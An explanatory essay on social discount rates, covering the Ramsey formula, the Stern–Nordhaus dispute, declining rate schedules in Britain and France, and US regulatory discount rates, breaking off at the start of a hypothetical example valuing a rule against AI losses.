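# Social discount rates and the value of reducing long-term AI risk

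## What is a social discount rate, and why did Stern and Nordhaus disagree about it?

A social discount rate is the yearly rate at which a public body reduces the value of future consumption when comparing it with consumption today. Governments need one whenever a policy costs money now and prevents harm later. Economists have argued about the right rate for about a century, most fiercely over very long-term problems such as nuclear waste and climate change. The rate also matters for regulating artificial intelligence, because some of the harms regulators hope to prevent may be decades away, while compliance costs start immediately.

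Discounting is the reverse of charging interest. In the example from *Debating Climate Economics* (2019), a person who borrows £100 at 3% owes £103 a year later, so £103 due next year has a present value of £100. The choice of rate hardly matters over one year but matters enormously over a century, because the reductions compound. At 3%, £100 due in a hundred years has a present value of about £5.20.

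### The Ramsey formula

A government can discount consumption or wellbeing. Discounting consumption means counting a dollar's worth of goods in 2100 for less than a dollar's worth today. Discounting wellbeing means counting a person's happiness or suffering in 2100 for less than the same happiness or suffering now. Someone who counts every life the same can still have reason to discount consumption. If people in 2100 are four times as rich, an extra dollar will do less for each of them than it would for someone today.

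In a 1928 paper on saving, the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey supplied the framework that connects the two. In it, a planner tries to maximize total utility (the economist's word for wellbeing) over all future years. The planner multiplies utility in year t by e^(−δt) before adding it to the total, where δ is the rate of pure time preference. If δ is zero, every year counts equally.

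Utility depends on consumption per person, C, and an extra unit of consumption adds C^(−η) to utility. The exponent η, the elasticity of marginal utility, determines how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. A person who is twice as rich gets half as much utility from an extra dollar if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2.

Now let the planner move one unit of consumption from today to year t:

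- Giving up the unit today costs C₀^(−η) of utility.
- If consumption grows at rate g, then consumption in year t is C₀e^(gt), and an extra unit adds C₀^(−η) × e^(−ηgt).
- The planner also applies the time weight e^(−δt), so a unit in year t is worth e^(−(δ + ηg)t) as much as a unit today.

This is the same as discounting consumption at a constant yearly rate, and the rate is

r = δ + ηg.

The equation also describes how much a society should save. If investments return more than δ + ηg, the planner should save more, and if they return less, the planner should save less. The return on capital therefore equals δ + ηg in an economy that saves the right amount. An economist can calculate r from the right-hand side, using ethical judgments and a growth forecast, or use the observed return on capital as r. The two methods would give the same answer in an ideal economy, but they give different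 answers in practice, and this is the source of most of the disagreement between Stern and Nordhaus.

Growth is the easiest of the three terms to estimate, at least for the past. *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) cites growth in consumption per person of about 2% a year in the western world over the last two centuries. For η, economists look at how people treat risk, how they spread spending over time and how much inequality they will tolerate, and published values run from about 0.5 to 4. η is hard to estimate partly because a single number has to represent all three attitudes, even though someone may hate gambling and not mind inequality much. *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review* (Beckerman and Hepburn, 2007) also makes this point about η having several roles. No market measures δ directly, so an economist must either choose it on ethical grounds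 or infer it by subtracting ηg from an observed interest rate.

Ramsey set the rate of pure time preference at zero on ethical grounds. He called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to weakness of imagination.

### Two rates for the same century

In 2006, Nicholas Stern, a former chief economist of the World Bank, published a review of climate economics for the British government that helped bring social discount rates to the attention of non-specialists. Stern called for the world to immediately start spending about 1% of GDP a year on curbing climate change. Most economists who had modelled the problem wanted to cut emissions slowly at first and more deeply over the following decades. The best known of them was William Nordhaus of Yale, who built the DICE model of the climate and the economy.

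Stern set δ at 0.1%, η at 1 and g at 1.3%, which gives a social discount rate of 1.4%. Nordhaus responded in a 2007 article in the *Journal of Economic Literature*, setting δ at 1.5%, η at 2 and g at about 2%, which gives a rate of about 5.5%.

Stern set δ at 0.1% a year to account for the chance that humanity dies out and future people never exist. He did not discount for impatience, because he held that a person's date of birth is no reason to count their wellbeing for less. The figure represents a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction each year, which compounds to nearly 10% over a century. Stern took this risk as given, so a policy that changes it needs different treatment.

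The history of Nordhaus's parameters shows that he chose δ and η as a pair, so that his model, DICE, would reproduce the returns that investors earn. In *Accounting for well-being*, the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta (2006) described an earlier version of DICE in which δ started at 3% and η was 1. With growth at 2%, those values give a rate of 5%, close to the 5.5% that Nordhaus later got from quite different values.

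William Cline had reached much the same conclusion as Stern in 1992, by similar reasoning. Martin Weitzman was closer to Nordhaus. In *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007), he offered a "trio of twos" as his rough guess at what most economists would accept. The last column below shows the present value of a $1 million loss a hundred years away at each rate.

| | δ | η | g | r | Present value |
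|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | 0% | 1.5 | 1% | 1.5% | $226,000 |
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249,000 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $4,700 |
| Weitzman's "trio of twos" | 2% | 2 | 2% | 6% | $2,900 |

The loss weighs about 53 times more at Stern's rate than at Nordhaus's.

To show how the dispute affects policy, Weitzman asked whether the world should give up 1% of GDP now to avoid damage worth 5% of GDP in a hundred years. Because the damage is a share of GDP, it grows with the economy, so the answer depends on the gap between r and g. When η is 1, that gap equals δ, however fast the economy grows. For the same climate damage, Stern's numbers give a gap of 0.1% and a benefit about 4.5 times the cost, while the trio of twos gives a gap of 4% and a benefit about a tenth of the cost.

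A full model gives a similar result. Nordhaus supplied Dasgupta with figures from DICE, which at the time put the damage from one extra ton of carbon at about $13. Stern's central figure was about $310. Replacing Nordhaus's δ with Stern's in DICE raised the estimate from $13 to about $150. So changing one ethical parameter raised the estimate more than elevenfold, and all the other differences between the two studies, including climate science, doubled it again.

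### Ethics or the market

Economists call Stern's approach prescriptive. It treats δ and η as moral quantities and interest rates as poor evidence about them, because interest rates reflect what living people do with their own money. A person is free to prefer a holiday this year to one next year, since both holidays are theirs. It doesn't follow that they may count a stranger's suffering for less because the stranger will be born in 2150, and that stranger can't trade in today's markets.

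Nordhaus took the descriptive approach, in which the discount rate must match the returns that people can actually get. There are two separate arguments for it. The first concerns who gets to decide. Weitzman, who sided with Nordhaus on this point, complained that Stern and Cline had substituted their own values for those that other people reveal when they save and invest. The second concerns what else the money could do, and it doesn't depend on any view about impatience. At 5.5%, $1 million grows to about $211 million in a century. If a climate project costs $1 million and prevents a loss of $50 million a hundred years from now, people in the future would be better off with the ordinary investment.

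I think most readers will find the argument from alternatives stronger, but it works only if somebody makes the ordinary investment and every generation in between leaves the proceeds alone. The money must also be able to make up for what was lost, and Weitzman found it hard to imagine which investments could substitute for extinct species and ruined ecosystems. Beckerman and Hepburn thought market rates had limited moral authority, but they also saw a danger in letting "philosopher kings" pick the rate instead.

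Nordhaus tried to show the consequences of Stern's ethics with an imaginary "wrinkle" in the climate system. Suppose scientists discover that this wrinkle will cost the world 0.1% of its consumption every year, forever, starting in 2200. Nordhaus calculated that, on Stern's method, people today should make a one-time payment of up to 56% of a year's world consumption, or about $30 trillion, to remove it. (The bare formula, with steady growth, gives about 80%.) With Nordhaus's own parameters, the formula gives roughly $2 billion.

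Thirty trillion dollars does sound like a mad amount to spend on so small a problem. A defender of Stern can reply that the loss is small only in any one year and never stops. With a gap of 0.1% between r and g, the years after 2200 count for as much as 800 years of the same loss undiscounted. The stronger reply is that the sum depends heavily on η. If we keep Stern's δ and growth rate but raise η to 2, the sum worth paying falls to about half a percent of a year's consumption. A higher η gives less weight to losses borne by richer people, and at 1.3% growth, people in 2200 would be some twelve times richer than the people paying to help them. So one can refuse to discount future lives and still reject spending the $30 trillion. The wrinkle is a good objection to combining a tiny δ with an η of 1, but a much weaker one to the tiny δ alone.

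Dasgupta criticized the same combination. He accepted a δ of 0.1% but objected to an η of 1, which he thought showed too little concern for equality between people. He tested these values in a model economy where investment returns 4% a year. The Ramsey formula then implies that consumption should grow at (4 − 0.1)/1 = 3.9% a year. If saving is the only source of growth, people must save 3.9/4, or 97.5%, of everything they produce. Dasgupta called this result "patently absurd", since Britain saved about 15% at the time.

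The arithmetic is right, but it depends heavily on that assumption about growth. The model has no technological progress, so people can get richer only by saving. Weitzman made the same objection with a general formula, s = (r − δ)/(ηr), where s is the share of income saved, even though he had noted a few pages earlier that in modern theory technology drives long-run growth. If technology instead raises consumption by 1.3% a year, and the owners of capital receive about a third of national income, the best saving rate on Stern's values is roughly a third. That is still about double the British figure, but nobody would have to impoverish themselves to reach it. The model without technology also gives a high saving rate for the critics' own parameters. Under the trio of twos, people would save a third of their income.

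Matching the market is also difficult because different assets have different returns. Weitzman put the real return on short-term US Treasury bills at about 1% a year and the return on shares at about 7%. A version of the Ramsey formula that allows for ordinary fluctuations in growth should explain both, but with the usual values of 2% a year for δ and 2 for η, it predicts 5.9% for Treasury bills and 6% for shares. Weitzman found that reproducing the actual returns would require a δ of 151% a year and an η of 150, which are too implausible to use in a climate model.

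The return a descriptive economist should use depends on whether a project's benefits rise and fall with the economy. Most climate models treat damage as a fraction of GDP, which points to the return on shares. But much of the harm would fall on farming, coasts and wild nature, which may depend little on progress in computing or medicine, and that points to a lower rate. Weitzman tried a case halfway between the two and got a rate of 1.7% for benefits a century off, because the lower rate dominates the average over long periods. An economist who starts from market returns can therefore arrive at a rate very close to Stern's.

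### Disaster as the reason to act early

Weitzman thought Stern's formal analysis was poor but his instinct might be right. Stern had written at length about climate catastrophes, but his headline numbers depended on a low discount rate. Weitzman wanted to base the argument on the catastrophes themselves. He read the 2007 projections of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, as implying a chance of very roughly 3% that the world would warm by more than 6°C within a century. Such warming would be outside all human experience, and ordinary savings would do little to compensate the people living through it.

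In the simple Ramsey formula, the growth rate g is a single known number. Weitzman treated it as uncertain, and its average and spread as uncertain too, because they must be estimated from limited evidence. This extra uncertainty raises the probability of very bad outcomes. An extra unit of consumption is worth most to people who have almost nothing, so those outcomes weigh heavily in the expected value of a unit delivered to the future, which is infinite in his example.

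The infinity arises because consumption in the model can fall arbitrarily close to zero, so it doesn't mean that society should spend everything. Weitzman acknowledged that the strength of the effect depends on what else is known in a given case. He concluded that economists who model only the middling outcomes must explain why they can leave out the disasters.

Spending on emissions cuts then resembles buying insurance more than saving for richer descendants. This explains Dasgupta's point that a higher η could call for either more or less spending on the climate. A higher η lowers the value of helping people who will be rich but raises the value of protecting people who may end up poor.

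This seems a better case for early action than a very low δ, because it can persuade people who reject Stern's ethics. But it doesn't establish how large the premium should be. Weitzman recommended a middle course of gradually tighter emissions cuts, substantial spending on detecting a catastrophe early, and open discussion of emergency measures. He left open whether Stern had been right for the wrong reasons. Stern's team later answered that they had been "right for the right reasons", because the case for strong action depends on the ethics as well as the risk.

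### What discounting experts recommend

To find out how far Stern and Nordhaus stood from the rest of their profession, Drupp and colleagues searched leading economics journals for people who had published on social discounting between 2000 and early 2014. They emailed a short questionnaire to all 627 people they found. By November 2014, 197 had replied, 185 of them with numerical answers, and a follow-up with people who had not answered the first emails brought in 14 more.

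Each expert gave long-term global values for g, δ, η and the risk-free interest rate. Each also recommended a social discount rate for projects that affect future generations, and gave the lowest and highest rates they would be comfortable recommending. The recommended rate did not have to follow from the other values, so the answers also show whether experts use the Ramsey formula at all.

The experts' median recommendation was 2%, and the mean was 2.27%. They disagreed about the best rate, with answers from 0 to 10%, but largely agreed about which rates were acceptable. A rate of 2% was acceptable to 77% of them, and 92% could accept some rate between 1% and 3%. Fewer accepted Stern's 1.4% (58%) or the 4.5% that Nordhaus used for the long term in 2008 (31%).

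That last comparison is a little unfair to Nordhaus. The questionnaire asked for a risk-free rate for discounting benefits already adjusted for risk, whereas the return on capital includes a reward for bearing risk. This difference may explain some of the gap between 2% and 4.5%.

The experts disagreed widely about δ. Zero was the most common answer, and 38% chose a value no higher than Stern's 0.1%, but the median was 0.5% and the mean 1.1%. Four in five wanted both ethics and market returns to count, so most were neither purely prescriptive nor purely descriptive. The median expert gave ethics 70% of the weight.

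Few of the experts seem to have relied on the plain Ramsey formula. When Drupp and colleagues put each expert's δ, η and g into it, the median result was 3%, one percentage point above the median recommendation. Only 36 experts had recommended exactly the rate that their parameters implied. Many explained in written comments why they had departed from the formula. Some cited uncertainty about growth, and others cited the increasing scarcity of nature. The twenty who mentioned discount rates that fall as the time horizon lengthens recommended rates 0.7 percentage points lower on average.

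## Should the discount rate fall for more distant years?

Nobody knows what interest rates or economic growth will be a hundred years from now. In 1998, Weitzman argued that this uncertainty is a reason to use lower discount rates for more distant years, even when the best guess about the rate is the same for every year. Economists call such a schedule a declining discount rate. The argument uses only arithmetic about averages and doesn't assume special concern for distant generations.

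### Average the factors, not the rates

Suppose a government wants the present value of $1 million due in a hundred years. It knows that the right discount rate is constant and equally likely to be 1% or 7%. With continuous compounding, the discount factor (the number you multiply a future sum by to get its present value) is e^(−rt), where r is the rate and t is the number of years.

- If the rate is 1%, the factor is e^(−1), and the money is worth about $368,000 today.
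- If the rate is 7%, the factor is e^(−7), and the money is worth about $900.
- The two cases are equally likely, so the expected present value is about $184,000.
- A single known rate of 1.7% would give the same $184,000.

Discounting at 4%, the average of the two rates, gives a present value of only $18,000, a tenth of the right answer. The result is too low because lowering the rate from 4% to 1% adds about $350,000 to the present value, while raising it to 7% subtracts only about $17,000.

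The 1.7% is the certainty-equivalent rate, the single rate that gives the same average discount factor as a set of uncertain rates. It falls as the horizon lengthens:

| Years ahead | Factor at 1% | Factor at 7% | Average factor | Certainty-equivalent rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.905 | 0.497 | 0.701 | 3.6% |
| 50 | 0.607 | 0.030 | 0.318 | 2.3% |
| 100 | 0.368 | 0.001 | 0.184 | 1.7% |
| 200 | 0.135 | 0.000001 | 0.068 | 1.35% |

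The lowest rate comes to dominate because the 7% case soon adds almost nothing to the average. After a century it supplies about a quarter of 1% of the total. From then on, the average factor is roughly half the factor at 1%. That halving adds less to the annual rate when it is spread over more years, so the certainty-equivalent rate approaches 1%.

All this depends on the rate staying where it starts. Suppose instead that each year the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%, regardless of the year before. A typical century would then contain about fifty years of each, and the certainty-equivalent rate would be 3.96% at every horizon. A distant benefit keeps a high present value only if rates stay low for a very long time.

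### Measuring the uncertainty

Weitzman asked more than 2,000 experts which interest rate they would use for climate projects, and in 2001 he treated the spread of their answers as the spread of possible rates. He fitted a gamma distribution to the answers, so economists call the method gamma discounting. Groom and Hepburn (2017) report in *Looking Back at Social Discounting Policy* that the certainty-equivalent rate falls from 4% to 1% over a 300-year horizon.

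The survey is weaker evidence than its size suggests. If 2,000 people guess the weight of an ox, their average may be nearly right even if their guesses vary enormously, and the lowest guess is no reason to think the ox might weigh that little. Freeman, Groom and Spackman (2018), in *Social Discount Rates for Cost-Benefit Analysis*, similarly argue that if the experts were forecasting the same future interest rate, answers near the average deserve more weight than Weitzman gave them, which changes the results. Equal weights are easier to defend if the answers were ethical opinions.

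In a 2003 paper, Richard Newell and William Pizer instead used two centuries of US interest rates to estimate how the rate moves from year to year and project the range of paths it might follow. They used two models. In the first, a random walk, each year's rate is the previous year's plus a random change, so shocks have a permanent effect. In the second, the rate gradually returns to a long-run average after a shock.

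Under the random walk model, the certainty-equivalent rate fell from 4% today to 2% after 100 years, 1% after 200 and 0.5% after 300. This nearly doubled the estimated value of cutting carbon emissions. The rate fell much more slowly in the model where shocks faded, so the result depends heavily on the choice of model, which even 200 years of data can't easily settle. In 2010, a US government working group on the cost of carbon emissions chose a flat 2.5% for long-term projects, which Groom and Hepburn describe as a compromise between the two models.

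### The same idea in the Ramsey formula

Weitzman's 1998 argument assumes the rate is uncertain without explaining why. Christian Gollier, an economist in Toulouse, traced the uncertainty to economic growth. He had started working on the problem after the French government asked him to evaluate investments in nuclear power, where decommissioning can take 150 to 1,000 years.

Suppose, in the Ramsey framework, that yearly growth in the logarithm of consumption follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and each year's growth is independent of the last. Averaging the utility of an extra unit, C^(−η), over all the possible outcomes, and then applying time preference, gives

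r = δ + ημ − ½η²σ².

The first two terms are the ordinary Ramsey formula. The last is a precautionary term, which lowers the rate because an extra unit of consumption is worth most to people who turn out to be poor.

The precautionary term is tiny for ordinary economic ups and downs. With η = 2 and σ = 2%, it equals ½ × 4 × 0.0004 = 0.0008, which lowers the rate by 0.08 percentage points. Freeman and colleagues get 0.15 points for Britain, where growth has been slightly more volatile.

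This deduction is also the same at every horizon if shocks are independent, because good and bad years partly offset each other and each extra year adds the same small amount to the variance of log consumption. If shocks persist, a bad decade makes the next decade likely to be bad too, so the variance grows more than in proportion to time and the discount rate falls as the horizon lengthens.

In the extreme case, the growth rate is unknown but constant. If δ is 1%, η is 2, and growth is equally likely to be zero or 3% a year forever, the Ramsey formula gives a discount rate of either 1% or 7%. The certainty-equivalent rates are then the same as those in the table above, so the two-rate example is equivalent to a simple case of uncertainty about long-run growth.

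### The Weitzman–Gollier puzzle

In 2004, Gollier showed that an equally natural calculation gives the opposite result. He carried the present cost forward instead of bringing the future benefit back to the present. In the same example, $1 invested for a century grows to $2.72 at 1% or $1,097 at 7%. The average is about $550, equivalent to growth at a single rate of 6.3%. By this method the rate rises with the horizon, from about 4.4% at ten years toward 7% in the very long run.

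Both methods use the same two rates and the same probabilities, but a policy could pass a test at 1.7% and fail it at 6.3%. Economists call this the Weitzman–Gollier puzzle.

Gollier and Weitzman resolved the puzzle together in 2010. The mistake is to value a future dollar equally in both cases. If the uncertainty comes from growth, people will be about 20 times as rich after a century with 3% annual growth as they would be without growth. With η = 2, an extra dollar is worth about 400 times as much to the poorer people. Weighting the two outcomes by the value of a dollar in each lowers the average of $2.72 and $1,097 to about $5.42, equivalent to a single rate of 1.7% over the century.

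Weitzman's original method needs no such correction in this example, because it compares dollars today, and people today are equally rich whichever future follows. Gollier and Weitzman showed more generally that the two methods agree if the weights reflect what a dollar is worth in each case and people are saving the right amount. If the rate is uncertain but permanent, the discount rate both methods give falls toward the lowest possible value for more distant years.

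This result applies to a benefit of known size. Many benefits grow with the economy, so they are largest when people need them least. In the example, a benefit proportional to consumption has a discount rate of 4% at every horizon, because the extra risk exactly offsets the decline. The case for falling rates is therefore strong for a benefit of known size, and stronger for protection against a disaster that would leave people poor.

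### Do declining rates make plans inconsistent?

A falling schedule can lead a government to abandon its own plans. Britain's 2003 schedule applied 3.5% to the first 30 years and 3% to years 31 to 75. Suppose a project would cost £100 in year 40 and return £103.20 in year 41. An official today would compare those two years at 3% and approve the project. An official who starts the schedule afresh in year 40 would use 3.5% and cancel it, even if nothing about the project or the economy had changed.

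People often discount their own money and time this way, steeply over the next few days and more gently after that. Economists use this pattern to explain procrastination and addiction. Some researchers argued that governments should discount the same way, since public policy ought to reflect what people want. But Groom and Hepburn found that this work did not decide policy, partly because it was a theory of irrational behaviour.

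The objection holds against a government that is simply more impatient about the near future, but not against Weitzman or Gollier, because their argument keeps δ constant. Their rates fall because of uncertainty, and people will learn more over time. By year 40, officials may know whether the rate is 1% or 7%. Today's officials would want the project to go ahead at 1% and be dropped at 7%, so using that knowledge to decide later is consistent with the original plan.

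This reply requires governments to re-estimate their rates instead of repeatedly restarting an old schedule. It also weakens the best defence of gamma discounting, which is that giving the experts equal weight seems reasonable if they disagreed about ethics. That kind of disagreement won't be settled by waiting, since nobody will discover in year 40 which value of δ was morally correct.

### Britain and France

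In 2003, Britain became the first country to put declining rates in its official guidance. The Green Book, the Treasury's manual for appraising public projects, cut the starting rate from 6% to 3.5% and set lower rates for later years, down to 1% beyond 300 years.

Politics and the efforts of individuals helped bring about the change, along with the theory. Groom and Hepburn, who both worked on the advice behind it, interviewed officials and found that many already thought 6% was too high. Tony Blair's government wanted to modernise the country, and civil servants worried that the old rate counted against long-term projects. David Pearce, an environmental economist at University College London, invited Gollier to present his work and proposed that the consultancy Oxera review the evidence. Two departments each paid £10,000 of Oxera's £20,000 fee. Ministers would probably have become involved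 if either department had paid more, but the interviewees disagreed about whether anyone had arranged the split to avoid this.

France followed in 2005 with a rate of 4%, falling to 2% after 30 years. The main argument came from Gollier's work, and the British precedent helped. A 2010 report proposed adding a premium for projects whose benefits rise and fall with the economy, but departments such as transport resisted because their rates would have become very high. The 2013 guidance used smaller premiums and set a rate of 2.5% for safe benefits, falling to 1.5% after 2070, while the premium for an average project rose from 2% to 3%. The total for an average project therefore stayed at 4.5%, and only projects safer than average got a falling rate. In 2021 France Stratégie, the government's planning body, revised the rates again, to 1.2% for safe benefits plus a premium of 2% for an average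 project.

The Dutch finance ministry also accepted the theory but kept a flat rate in 2015. Real interest rates were already at zero, and officials did not want a schedule in which the discount rate went negative.

Britain has since reconsidered its schedule. HM Treasury has limited present-value calculations to 125 years since 2018, so the lowest rates had already dropped out of use. In the *Green Book Discount Rate Review* for the Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) pointed out that the original steps came from old models and American interest rates. They re-estimated the steps using British consumption from 1830 to 2025.

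The new data supported a smaller decline. Growth shocks in Britain had been too mild and short-lived to justify much of a fall in the discount rate under the standard model. Freeman and Groom found a strong decline only when they allowed for a possible long period of slower growth. Many people in their survey expected a slowdown like this, with growth drifting from 1.5% to 1% over the next century. The review recommended a total fall of 0.75 percentage points.

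| Years ahead | 2003 schedule | 2026 recommendation, standard projects | 2026 recommendation, social insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 31–75 | 3.0% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| 76–125 | 2.5% | 2.25% | 0.75% |
| 126–200 | 2.0% | No set rate | No set rate |
| 201–300 | 1.5% | No set rate | No set rate |
| Over 300 | 1.0% | No set rate | No set rate |

Each rate applies only to the years in its own row. A benefit of £1 million in a hundred years has a present value of about £51,000 under the 2003 schedule and £78,000 under the one recommended for standard projects. Beyond 125 years, Freeman and Groom thought that tiny changes in assumptions affected the answer too much, so they recommended a full analysis of the project's effects on welfare instead.

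The last column covers projects, such as pandemic preparation, that pay off mainly when society is in serious trouble. At those rates, the same expected benefit has a present value of about £339,000, more than four times the standard figure. The risk of rare disasters also lowers the recommended rates for ordinary projects. Freeman and Groom took half a percentage point off the Ramsey rate to allow for it, several times the deduction for ordinary fluctuations in growth.

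In the October 2026 budget, the British government confirmed a cut in the headline rate from 3.5% to 3%. It accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part (University of York, 2026), and committed to reviewing the rate every five years.

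## Which rates do US agencies use, and how would they value a rule against AI harm?

In 2003, the year Britain adopted its falling schedule, the United States settled on two flat discount rates, 3% and 7%. They appear in Circular A-4, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) guidance to agencies on weighing the costs and benefits of regulations. Presidents have required this analysis for major rules since Ronald Reagan's 1981 order, and OMB's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews the results. A major AI safety rule from an executive agency would go through the same process.

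### Two rates for two kinds of cost

John Graham, who headed OIRA when Circular A-4 came out in 2003, recalled that OMB had generally wanted a single rate of 7% after inflation until then. OMB drafted the new version with the Council of Economic Advisers, the president's in-house economists. Bolten (2003) told agencies in *OMB Circular No. A-4, "Regulatory Analysis"* that the draft had then gone through public comment and outside peer review.

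The 3% rate is an estimate of the social rate of time preference, the rate at which society would trade consumption now for consumption later. People who buy government bonds give up spending now for a safe return later, so the yield shows roughly what return they require to wait. Between 1973 and 2003, ten-year Treasury notes paid an average of 8.1% a year while consumer prices rose 5.0% a year, leaving a return of 3.1% after inflation.

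The 7% rate is an estimate of the social opportunity cost of capital, the pre-tax return that private investment would have earned if a policy had not displaced it. The estimate includes returns on real estate and small businesses as well as corporations.

The two rates would be equal in an economy without taxes or risk. In practice, a company might earn 7% on a new machine, but taxes take part of that and investors want some of the rest as payment for bearing risk, so a person who saves without taking risk earns much less. Society still gets the whole 7%, because it also benefits from what the taxes pay for.

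The right rate therefore depends on who bears the cost of a rule. If companies pass the cost on through higher prices, consumers buy less today, and 3% is appropriate. If companies cancel investments to pay for compliance, society loses what those investments would have earned, and the rate should be 7%. An agency often can't tell which will happen, so the 2003 circular requires it to report results at both rates.

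For rules that affect later generations, the circular also suggests a sensitivity test at a lower positive rate, partly because people in the future have no say in the decision. It doesn't specify the rate.

### The 2017 case for lower rates

By 2017, the evidence behind the 3% rate was badly out of date. The Obama White House published the Council of Economic Advisers' *Discounting for Public Policy* in January 2017, its last month. Administration forecasts of the long-run real yield on ten-year Treasury notes had fallen from 3.5% in 1992 to 3.3% in 2003 and were now 1.4%. The Congressional Budget Office forecast 1.2%, and the consensus of private forecasters was 1.5%.

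Yields had fallen in most rich countries, and the fall began nearly twenty years before the 2008 financial crisis, so the crisis couldn't fully explain it. The Council also pointed to slower productivity growth and to changes in saving and investment around the world. It expected rates to stay low.

Bonds don't last long enough to show how people value benefits a century away, but home prices offer some evidence. In Britain and Singapore, some homes are sold outright and others on leases of 100 years or more. The difference in price shows what buyers will pay today for the use of a home after the lease ends. In a study the Council cited, households discounted such distant benefits at less than 2.6% a year, which the Council considered consistent with a very long-run rate of about 1%.

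The 7% rate was harder to challenge, because the measured return on capital had not fallen. It averaged 7.1% from 1947 to 2014, with no clear trend. But the Council gave several reasons to doubt that this number was the true opportunity cost:

- **Measurement error.** Statisticians divide all the income from capital by the value of the capital stock, and they have to estimate both. For example, a shopkeeper's income is partly pay for work and partly a return on the shop.
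- **Risk.** Some of the 7% is a reward for bearing risk. Economists disagree about whether a government should count it when evaluating a rule.
- **Market power.** A company with few competitors can earn high profits by charging high prices. Those profits raise the measured return without showing that another dollar of investment would produce much for society.
- **Side effects.** A polluting factory earns more for its owners than it is worth to everyone else.

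The Council was also suspicious of the growing gap between the measured return on capital and Treasury yields. If the gap were real, the extra return investors demand for holding risky assets should have been rising, but other measures of it showed no long-term increase. A simpler explanation was that at least part of the 7% was measurement error. Growing market power could also have kept the measured return steady while the true social return fell.

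These are good reasons to distrust the 7%, but some suggest it is too high and others that it is too low. Investment is worth more to society than to the investor when it has positive side effects, as when other companies learn from an invention. This matters for AI because a rule could displace research as well as data centers.

The Council concluded that the lower rate should be at most 2% and that the upper rate should probably come down too, though it gave no number for the upper rate. It called declining schedules promising but technically unsettled, and it took no side on pure time preference. The brief didn't change the circular, so agencies kept using 3% and 7%.

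### The 2% rate and its withdrawal

The Biden administration proposed new rates in April 2023. OMB repeated the 2003 calculation with newer data, averaging the real yield on ten-year Treasury notes from 1993 to 2022, and got 1.7%. The final circular in November raised this to 2%. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025) explains that OMB had switched to a measure of inflation that better reflects how people substitute cheaper goods when prices rise. Inflation is about 0.3 percentage points a year lower on that measure, which raises the real yield by the same amount.

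OMB (2023) adopted lower discount rates for distant years, using Weitzman's method of averaging discount factors. It simulated 100,000 possible interest-rate paths, each combining permanent and temporary shocks. The resulting discount rate stays at 2% until 2079, then falls in steps to 1.1% for 2164–2172.

The new circular applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from January 2025. At the end of that month, President Trump ordered OMB to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 version, which OMB did in February. The advocacy group EDGI objected in *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* that OMB had made the change without peer review or public comment. In April 2025, OMB Director Vought also restored the 1992 version of Circular A-94, the companion guidance on federal spending (*Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*,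 2025).

The 2003 rates still appear to be in force in late 2026. OMB (2026) published new discount rates in March, but only for decisions such as whether the government should lease or buy a building, and its memo expressly excludes regulatory analysis.

In January 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency made a change that may matter more for some rules. It decided to stop putting a dollar value on the health benefits of its air pollution limits, according to *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* (Feldscher, 2026). A benefit with no dollar value adds nothing to the total at any discount rate. Many harms from AI are difficult to price, so the benefits of an AI rule could be left out in the same way.

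### Objections to the 2023 rate

The reversal is weak evidence that economists had rejected 2%. Kip Viscusi, a Vanderbilt economist and one of OMB's peer reviewers, had asked for 2% in *Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions* and thought the draft's 1.7% was too finely tuned. His main objection to the circular was that it let agencies give extra weight to gains for poorer households. He thought even a centrist Democratic administration would probably have revoked the circular over those weights.

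Viscusi objected to relying on a single rate. He wanted agencies to show results at 3% as well, because the Federal Reserve might have been holding interest rates down temporarily, and because a second rate would make new analyses comparable with old ones. He also warned that courts may strike down a rule if the agency can't justify its discount rate on economic grounds, and that citing OMB's guidance isn't enough. Showing a second rate seems sensible, since it takes almost no extra work and a rule that passes a cost-benefit test at both rates is more likely to survive a change of president.

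Joskow, Knittel and other economists at MIT made a more basic criticism in *Comments on Draft Revisions to OMB Circulars A-4 and A-94* (2023). They argued that a Treasury yield is the wrong rate for costs and benefits that rise and fall with the economy. Their example was a rule that reduces the output of oil refineries, which would lose the most revenue in good times, when demand for oil is high. Investors pay less for such income, so a private company would discount it at a higher rate. An agency that discounted the lost revenue at the Treasury rate would overstate the cost of the rule.

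OMB partly accepted this. The final circular included guidance on adjusting the discount rate for risk, based on the extra return investors demand for economy-wide risk and how closely a rule's effects rise and fall with the economy. This adjustment could favor a rule against AI disasters, for the same reason Freeman and Groom recommended lower rates for pandemic preparation. But if the disaster would strike a society that AI had already made rich, the adjustment could count against the rule.

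The MIT economists also wanted OMB to use expected future interest rates instead of a thirty-year average of past ones. OMB kept the average but planned to update it every three years. The economists supported lower rates for distant years but worried that a detailed schedule suggested false precision. The draft listed eight rates, and the final version listed ten.

The remaining dispute was about whether an agency that uses only 2% ignores the 7% that companies could have earned on displaced investment. Pizer and Prest (2025), in *Circular A-4*, explain that OMB replaced the 7% rate with the shadow price of capital. An agency using this method counts a dollar of lost investment as more than a dollar of cost, then discounts everything at the lower rate.

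In the simplest version, a dollar invested at 7% pays 7 cents a year indefinitely. At a discount rate of 2%, that income has a present value of $0.07/0.02, or $3.50. The agency therefore records a cost of $3.50 for each dollar of investment a rule displaces and $1 for each dollar of consumption.

This method gives the same answer as discounting at 7% for a rule whose benefits arrive in equal amounts every year forever, but a very different answer for a single benefit in the distant future.

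### A hypothetical rule against a $1 trillion loss

Suppose a rule costs $500 million now and makes a $1 trillion loss from AI one percentage point less likely. These numbers are invented, and the loss is a fixed sum of money with no deaths. Before discounting, the expected benefit is 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion, which is twenty times the cost.

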